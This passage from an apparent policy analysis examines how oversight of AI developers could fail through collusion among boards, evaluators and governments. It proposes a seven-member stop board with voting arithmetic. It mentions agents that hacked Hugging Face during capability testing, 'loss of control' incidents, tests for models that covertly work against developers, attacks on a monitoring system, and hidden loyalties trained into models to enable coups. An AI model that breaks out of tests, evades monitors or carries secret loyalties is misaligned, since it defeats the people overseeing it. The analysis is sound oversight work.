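The prospectus also provides for the Trust's share to cease to exist. If that happens, or if someone not committed to Anthropic's mission acquires the share, the directors must still follow the company's public benefit provisions, The Standard reports. But they would judge their own compliance, and no independent body would choose them.

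### Who could sue Anthropic

Under the trust agreement, the company can enforce the Trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, according to Anthropic's description quoted in the AI Lab Watch post. All of them may have a financial reason not to enforce it.

Listing the shares has also given smaller shareholders a way to sue the directors. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance its purpose against profit. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which was about $19 billion of stock at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough, which an advocacy group could raise.

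A shareholder suit might still lose. The law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it, unless no sensible person could have approved it. The suit would also address how the directors balanced competing interests, not whether the founders and employees should have overruled the Trust. And a person harmed by one of Anthropic's models can't bring one without owning shares.

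### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. On 17 November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Two groups with no votes on the board forced out a majority of its members without amending the charter, because they could severely damage the company if the board refused. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so this was not a clean test of a safety check. But it shows that amendment rules can't protect a board whose members will resign under pressure. Having someone outside the dispute choose the replacements would help, because the people applying the pressure wouldn't know whom they would get.

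In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. The power over directors matters more than the stake, and it doesn't depend on owning most of the shares. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing but set no date for it. Selling new shares would shrink the Foundation's 26% stake but would not by itself remove its power to appoint directors.

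The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can block a release but doesn't have to approve it, so colluders who want a dangerous model released only have to keep the committee from intervening.

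The Foundation's board and the company's board are close to being a single party, because largely the same people run both organisations. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law quoted by Stokel-Walker, notes that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made some exceptions, including the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's board. Another is Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

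### What the attorneys general can do

If the Foundation's board were free to change these arrangements, a majority of its directors could close the committee or replace its chair. The main obstacle is a set of promises to two states. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and those of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's reorganisation before it went ahead. A memorandum with California's attorney general records the Foundation's power over the company's directors and the committee's power to stop a release. Delaware's attorney general addressed Kolter's position on the Foundation's board when she announced that she had completed her own review.

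These promises give outsiders with no shares in OpenAI some control over the amendment rule. But the parties to an agreement can usually change it together, so OpenAI and California's attorney general could probably relax any term that appears only in California's agreement. A term in both states' agreements is safer because OpenAI would need both states to agree to relax it. A designer therefore has good reason to put every important promise in both agreements.

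An attorney general can also let a promise lapse by not enforcing it. This is easier for colluders than rewriting the promise, because it requires no announcement and leaves no new text to challenge. Voters in both states elect their attorney general every four years, so they can punish neglect if they find out about it. California has reasons to be lenient, since OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state taxes the gains of OpenAI's employees. The federal government might acquire a similar interest. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reported in June 2026 that the company was discussing a government stake with the Trump administration.

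Other people have less power to intervene. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. A judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed too late, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) report in *OpenAI files for IPO* that his lawyer plans to appeal. A smaller donor is unlikely to be a dependable enforcer when even one of the richest people in the world can lose by filing late.

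OpenAI's shareholders can bring the same kind of suit as Anthropic's, but while OpenAI remains private they must own at least 2% of it, worth about $17 billion at its March 2026 valuation. The Foundation qualifies with its 26%, but its directors would have to authorise a suit against a board on which many of them sit.

Both states could close part of this gap without taking on enforcement work. They could ask OpenAI to agree that no change to the terms takes effect until 60 days after it is published, and that any Foundation director who doesn't sit on the company's board may ask a court to enforce the terms. Kolter or Christiano could then act alone if OpenAI and an attorney general quietly agreed to drop the committee.

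## Which pairs could collude in the oversight of AI developers

Three kinds of party oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models: the developers themselves, governments, and evaluators, which are outside organisations that test the models or audit a developer's safety practices. They don't act through a board with seats and a voting threshold, and no voting rule can protect three parties against every pair among them. The public's protection therefore depends on who can still act when two of them collude.

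### Four layers, two parties

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) The National Law Review describes the four layers of control that the companies promised:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, watching for risks such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
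2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

These layers involve at most two parties. The company employs the people in the first two layers, draws the committee from its own board and chooses the evaluator. The accord doesn't define independence, set standards for evaluators or require anyone to publish a report. It has no penalties or supervising agency. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

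A company that breaks these promises could still face legal trouble. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company for breaking a public promise. The law firm Arnold & Porter adds in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign, which could help someone suing a developer for negligence. The FTC is a less reliable enforcer because the president, who signed the accord alongside the companies, can now dismiss its commissioners at will.

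### What the laws add

California has firmer powers under SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes two more laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him in November on requiring the most powerful developers to embed evaluators and on setting standards for an adequate audit.

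The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk in Europe. The Commission selects the panel's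 members and doesn't have to act on their alert.

| Overseer | Demand information | Publish findings | Fine | Stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Only what its contract allows | Usually after redactions, sometimes only with the developer's approval | No | No |
| Developer's board committee | Yes | If the company agrees | No | At OpenAI, yes |
| US federal government | Mostly by request, or in a legal investigation | Yes | Perhaps, for a broken promise | No general power, though it has used export controls |
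| California's attorney general | In an investigation or lawsuit | In court filings | Up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53 | Only by asking a court |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the European market |
| EU scientific panel | Through the Commission | Through an alert to the Commission | No | No |

The Commission's power to withdraw a model has a large gap, because a developer could take the model off sale in Europe and keep using it in its California offices. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 began inside developers' own tests.

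### The evaluators' contracts

The best known of these incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) could hack into computers. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a software company. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators place staff inside the company and publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access".

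Anthropic and OpenAI have since signed several agreements. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the terms of the four agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
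|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI | Risks, incidents and practices, through six staff with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Findings that Anthropic can't veto, with narrow redactions that METR can question in public |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of one risk report | What Anthropic approves |
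| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | Findings, after redactions |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
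| OpenAI | Goodfire | Training runs, to help monitor and debug them | Some findings, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic also chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, so it gains when Anthropic's models sell.

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to what the two chief executives promised, though customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. OpenAI's agreements are much narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's story, which Boise State Public Radio carries as *OpenAI announces new AI safety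 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

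### Developer and evaluator

An evaluator has reasons to please a developer even when the developer doesn't pay it. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for this work, although developers supply access and tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. It therefore doesn't need developers' fees, but it does need a developer's permission to examine unreleased models.

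Anthropic's rules give newer evaluators a further reason to be careful about criticizing it. They start in the lowest of three tiers, where they need approval to publish, and Anthropic decides who moves up. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. Starting with tighter limits is sensible when a new evaluator will handle trade secrets, but it also means SecureBio could lose the chance to move up by writing a harsh report.

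Evaluators have acknowledged this kind of pressure. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face hack from inside OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they said they changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI, which also redacted nonpublic information. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they also said they had weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

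METR and Redwood told the public about this and stood by their findings, so it isn't collusion, but it shows how an honest evaluator can soften a report without any bribe or threat. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both new evaluator laws, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, less than a month after their public promises. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Most technology companies use similar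 clauses, but a developer could call almost any embarrassing fact about a model confidential.

A developer doesn't have to edit a report if it can keep the evaluator from examining what it wants hidden. Bac and Kucuksenel's distinction between buying a false report and buying no monitoring applies here. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour at OpenAI but was given one training run to examine. OpenAI disclosed the narrower scope in a footnote, so it wasn't secret. But if an evaluator privately agreed to leave out the run that worried it, every line of the report could still be accurate.

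OpenAI's division of the work also makes a secret deal easier. Each of its four evaluators has a separate subject, so if only Apollo sees evidence of a fault, OpenAI needs to persuade only Apollo to keep it secret. The 200 or more researchers who signed a public letter on evaluators' independence in September recommended a better arrangement, in which several groups get the same access as a developer's own safety staff.

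A developer can also lawfully reward an evaluator, for example by buying it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but an evaluator's owners may still keep in mind that the company they are assessing could one day make them rich. The field is also small. METR, for example, began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

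None of this proves that any evaluator has secretly agreed to hide a danger, and there is some evidence against it. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about those weaknesses.

If an evaluator did collude, the public would have to rely on officials with independent legal powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can't end a lawsuit by withdrawing access, as it could an evaluation. The European Commission can also demand documents. But both need a reason to investigate, and they may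 not have one if the evaluator's report is reassuring.

Some contracts also let an evaluator report that a developer held something back. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A regulator who reads this explanation knows what to ask for. But this protects the public only when the developer acts alone, because an evaluator colluding with the developer would leave the refusal out of its report.

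### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports what each said about the reasons:

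- Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
- Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing.
- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and hadn't been able to get the IT staff to remove it.

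Korbak also wrote in a post, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. In its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but declined to discuss the details. It told NPR, in a story KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

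Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to describe the leak. But the dismissals also removed the main technical contact for the people who investigated OpenAI's worst incident. Whatever OpenAI intended, other employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Private evaluators aren't on that list, so an employee who discovers a danger is safer telling the state than telling METR. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee has some independence. Its chair testified that it had twice formally asked for a model's release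 to be delayed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But no rule requires the committee to publish its view of the dismissals.

### Who should choose the evaluator

The Cato Institute supports letting each developer choose a private auditor, who would not need a government licence. It argues that auditors understand the technology better than officials do and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. It also argues that their reports would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. Cato thinks licensing would bring familiar problems and would not guarantee quality.

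The best objection is that this could repeat the mistakes of the credit rating business. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists makes that comparison and suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that a firm shouldn't audit controls it helped to design, and asks for minimum qualifications and outside checks on evaluators' work. She runs a company that sells accredited audits and would gain from such rules, but her point about design is good. Goodfire, for example, will help OpenAI debug its training runs and also publish findings from them.

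Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that organisations do the minimum when they audit only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for evaluators to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that invite evaluators in for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that.

The critics have the stronger case on who should choose and pay auditors. The Gujarat trial showed what can happen when the company under audit does neither. Cato's preference for private expertise fits that result, since the Gujarat auditors were also private. But Cato's distrust of government licensing deserves more weight than its critics usually give it. Letting an official decide who may work as an evaluator takes away some of the developer's hold over evaluators but gives the official a hold over them. Drawing evaluators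 by lot from a list that no single party controls avoids both problems.

### The government as customer, promoter and regulator

The federal government buys AI, promotes the American AI industry and decides whether to prosecute it. Developers want contracts and light regulation, and the government wants powerful models and an industry that leads the world, so each has something to offer the other in private.

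The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November 2026, combines two of these roles. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation, bring charges or settle. This may do no more than keep two offices from duplicating each other's work, but it gives a few political appointees a chance to stop a case before the public hears of it.

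Other ties are also public, such as OpenAI's talks about a government stake. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a critical commentary, notes that large technology companies donated to the president's new White House ballroom and want government contracts. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading developers in August to discuss rules for frontier models, then kept the resulting framework private. Smaller companies complained. There may be good security reasons for secrecy, since a list of tests can help somebody cheat on them, but outsiders can't check whether the framework favours the companies that attended the meeting.

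These facts show a motive and an opportunity, but not that an official has dropped a case or ignored a danger in exchange for a favour.

The government can also threaten a developer instead of helping it. Cato supports the accord but objects that it doesn't limit what officials may do to a company they think has broken the accord. Cato cites export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which it regards as close to a sales ban, and the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic fought that decision publicly and in court. A company with less money might have given in quietly, which would have created a hidden agreement with the government.

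The accord has not produced an independent federal overseer. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the president put the director of national intelligence in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, which has told developers to report incidents. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) covers its first meeting. Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. If he can appoint and dismiss all ten members, they may count as one party, however they vote.

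Anyone who suspects such a deal has to look outside the federal executive branch for help. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, and Bonta's lawsuit shows that one of them will act against a developer the federal government favours. The European Commission is even more independent of the president, although he can put pressure on it through trade policy. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. Congressional committees can summon executives and demand documents, and the evidence on divided government suggests that a real investigation is more likely than if the president's party controlled Congress.

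Federal lawsuits could weaken the state remedy. The new Justice Department task force absorbs one set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. If a developer and the federal government both disliked California's rules, the department could sue California publicly, and the developer would benefit without acting or needing a secret agreement.

### AI-enabled coups

The worst thing a developer and a government could do together is seize power in a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group do this, even in an established democracy.

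The argument starts from a weakness in ordinary coups. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and many of them can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the dictator would no longer need their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state could replace people in the army and civil service with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader.
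- Someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that the government and army later adopt. If those models helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

A developer's chief executive and a head of government could collude because each has powers the other lacks. The chief executive controls the models and their training, while the head of government commands the army and can classify the project so that nobody else may ask about it.

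This scenario would destroy the other remedies. A judge can order a plant to close because police officers and officials will carry out the order. If AI systems loyal to the colluders had taken over that work, a court could rule against the colluders, but no one would enforce the ruling. Any remedy would have to come before the armed forces depended on such systems.

Nobody has shown that a developer or an official is planning a coup. The argument concerns systems that could replace most of a state's staff. A government would need years to install them, and many people could object during that time. A hidden loyalty in such a system would also have to survive tests by engineers who weren't part of the plot. Sceptics can reasonably think some of those engineers would notice and speak up. How reassuring this is depends on whether people still do the testing and whether those who speak up keep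 their jobs.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and sharing access to the most capable systems among several institutions. Each additional institution with access is another place where a thief or a spy could get in. The audits look less risky, but the contracts signed so far don't clearly cover them. Apollo will test whether OpenAI's models could act covertly against their developers' intentions. A loyalty ordered by the developer's own leaders would match those intentions, so a model with such a loyalty might pass the test.

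### Government and evaluator

A government and an evaluator could collude to hurt or help a developer. Suppose an official dislikes a company and decides which evaluators may see classified evidence. The official could let an evaluator know that its access depends on a damaging report. The same official could ask for a gentle report on a company that has pleased the president.

When the evaluator belongs to the government, the two are already a single party. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both do useful work testing models for developers under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US centre found two flaws in an agent and combined them into an attack that took control about half the time. But the centre is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss.

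The accord gives this pair little formal power because it creates no government-appointed auditor or common test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. California's registry could give them more, depending on how easily officials can refuse or remove an evaluator. No public evidence shows that an American government has used an evaluator to punish or favour a developer. The measures against Anthropic show that the federal government can punish a company, but nobody has shown that an evaluator took part.

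The remedies depend heavily on who is harmed. A developer that receives an unfair report has lawyers, money and the evidence on its own computers. It can go to court, publish its test results and invite a second evaluator to repeat the work. If the report is too favourable, the people at risk usually don't know it is wrong, and the developer has no reason to tell them. They would need an evaluator outside the arrangement with the same access, or a state or foreign regulator that runs its own tests. Lawmakers should therefore worry more about collusion that favours a developer than about collusion against one.

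### Two developers

Developers could also collude with each other. The six companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could privately settle on tests that all their models already pass. Fierce competition between them makes this less likely. Altman, for example, made his promise about evaluators after Anthropic had made one. But competition may not be enough to prevent collusion, because a weak standard would save them all money. Neither smaller companies nor the public are represented at these meetings. Competition law forbids some secret agreements between rivals, and state attorneys general can enforce it without federal help, but a court might hesitate to question a standard that the companies present as a safety measure.

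### The pairs and the remedies that survive

The last column lists only steps that somebody can take without the consent of either colluding party.

| Pair | What the public record shows | Possible, but not documented | Remedies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and evaluator | The developer chooses the evaluator, limits its access and can redact its reports; METR and Redwood weighed the risk of deterring developers | A secret agreement to leave out a dangerous finding | A state lawsuit; the European Commission's power to demand documents; staff who report to the attorney general; a second evaluator that already has access |
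| Developer and US federal government | Contracts, donations, a private framework, and one task force that both coordinates cases and promotes innovation | A dropped case in return for a favour; a company that gives in to a threat; an AI-enabled coup | State attorneys general; the European Commission; Congress; the courts, as long as officials still obey them |
| US federal government and evaluator | Voluntary testing by a government centre; penalties against Anthropic, with no known role for an evaluator | A biased report that punishes or favours a company | A lawsuit by the company, if the report harms it; state or European regulators, if the report protects it |
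| Two developers | An open agreement to write safety standards together | A secret agreement to keep the standards weak | Competition cases brought by states; the European Commission; evaluators who use stricter tests |

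## A worked design for a board that can stop an AI developer

In the United States, nobody outside an AI company has a general power to halt the training or release of a model. Even inside a company, it can be unclear who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly leaves release decisions to its board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

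### Who should be able to order a stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It objects that the evaluators now entering AI companies can watch, warn and publish but can't stop anything. It proposes a supervisor instead, an independent team inside each developer that can halt three kinds of action: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting agents work outside a sealed test environment.

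A pooled fund would pay the team. Any concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the company's board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person who doesn't report to the chief executive would hold the stop. There would also be a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend. (Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.)

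Giving one person the power to stop a developer makes stopping fast, but the developer then has to win over only that person to prevent it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have someone record and review the supervisor's decisions not to act, which helps as long as the reviewer sees the same evidence as the supervisor.

The independent body would have five to seven members from different fields, with no seat for any company or fund it judges. The paper doesn't say how many votes they would need to extend a stop. Its only voting rule is that removing a member takes a majority of the other members. On a full body of five, that means three votes out of four, so two colluders can't remove anyone. But if one seat is empty and the rule counts only current members, the two colluders are a majority of the three who vote on removing an honest member. They can remove both honest members, one after the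 other. Requiring three votes even when seats are empty would prevent this, but it would also prevent the two honest members from removing a colluder.

No contributor could supply more than 20% of the body's money, so the body would need at least five contributors. If one of five equal contributors left, the other four would each have to supply 25%, which is over the limit. Under the paper's design, the body would receive two years of funding in advance, so it would have some time to find a replacement.

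In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes giving public servants the power to stop a developer. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a set size, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. They could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. The essay doesn't specify how many officials would have to agree to a stop. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, because it gives officials so much discretion.

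Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, warns that since *Trump v. Slaughter* any federal official with such a power would answer to the president. That would include the office Senator John Thune wants, which could block a model's release. Gadinis would rather have an independent board write safety standards and auditors check that developers meet them, as in accounting. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* makes a similar proposal.

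Members of the international accounting board work full time, give up their ties to firms and are paid by a foundation they don't control. A group of public regulators can veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. This keeps regulators out of the board's individual decisions, though a veto can leave seats empty.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what users may post, published *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026), a member of the board, draws on her experience there to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Her colleagues' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, in Tech Policy Press, urges developers to consider independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish reasoned opinions.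 It adds that Anthropic's published principles for Claude have no enforcement mechanism. Published opinions would help expose collusion, but an opinion that arrives after a release may be too late.

Two recent proposals would involve the courts. In one, from November 2026, California's government recommended letting state officials halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts on them.

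Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that under Anthropic's draft federal bill, only federal judges in Washington could halt a model, and only the Commerce Department could ask them to. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of causing at least $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. That threshold, which critics dislike, is close to California's existing definition of a catastrophic risk. The greater weakness is that the department and a judge must both agree to a halt. If a developer and the administration colluded, the department could decline to ask, and nobody else could go to the court.

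### Seven members from seven appointers

The following design is an invented illustration, like the chlorine plant's board, and none of the people above proposed it. A state law creates a board of seven, because a president could probably dismiss the members of a federal one. Each of these appointers chooses one member:

- the governor
- the largest opposition party in the legislature
- an association of universities
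- a society of computer security engineers
- an association of public health officials
- a group of insurers
- a federation of consumer groups

No developer appoints anyone to the board. Insurers are included because they would have to pay for some of the damage. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related argument for compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their judgements of risk.

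| Members who must agree | What they can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Demand records, publish a dissent or refer a case to a court |
| 3 | Stop a training run, a release or a model already in use for 14 days |
| 5 | Clear a release, lift a stop or remove a member |

A developer can't release a powerful new model until the board clears it. Training and models already in use continue unless three members stop them. A stop also covers the developer's own use of the model and overrides any earlier clearance. It ends after 14 days unless a court extends it. Three members need new evidence to stop the same model again.

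Lifting a stop early takes five votes, so the four members who didn't vote for the stop must persuade at least one who did.

The board needs a short list, like the one in *Who Can Say No?*, of decisions it must review. Gadinis reports that Microsoft's internal committee on sensitive uses of AI handled 450 cases in the past year, which is too many for seven people to study properly.

### Two members collude

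Suppose two members secretly agree to approve the release of a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Release requires five votes, so even if two honest colleagues misread the test results and vote with them, they are one vote short.

Suppose a rival pays two members to keep a safe model off the market. The other five can still clear it, but only if they all agree. If each honest member misjudges one case in five, as in the earlier example, all five will be right only a third of the time. Two colluders could therefore block about two-thirds of safe releases without recruiting anyone else.

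They would find it much harder to protect a dangerous model already in use. The other five members need only three votes to stop it, and at the same error rate they would get those votes 94% of the time.

### Two members collude while a seat is empty

If one seat is empty, only four honest members remain, so the two colluders can block every release. The four also can't lift a mistaken stop or remove the colluders. They can still impose a stop, so the public keeps most of its protection and the developer suffers the harm. To cause this harm, a rival would need to control two members while a late appointment left a seat empty.

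One fix is for each appointer to name an alternate along with the member. The alternate takes over as soon as the seat becomes empty, or when the member must step aside over a conflict of interest. The board then needs fourteen suitable people instead of seven, all with pay, security checks and protection from threats. Alternates must read the files to be well prepared, which adds seven people who might leak them. A developer that prefers an alternate might also push the member into resigning, so alternates should fill an empty seat only until the appointer chooses a replacement.

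The other repair is to let four members clear a release. This requires no setup, but it makes dangerous releases easier to clear. The table uses the same error rate.

| Situation | Five votes: bad release cleared | Five votes: good release blocked | Four votes: bad release cleared | Four votes: good release blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colluders, no empty seats | 0.5% | 14.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
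| Two colluders, no empty seats | 5.8% | 67.2% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| Two colluders, one empty seat | 2.7% | 100% | 18.1% | 59.0% |

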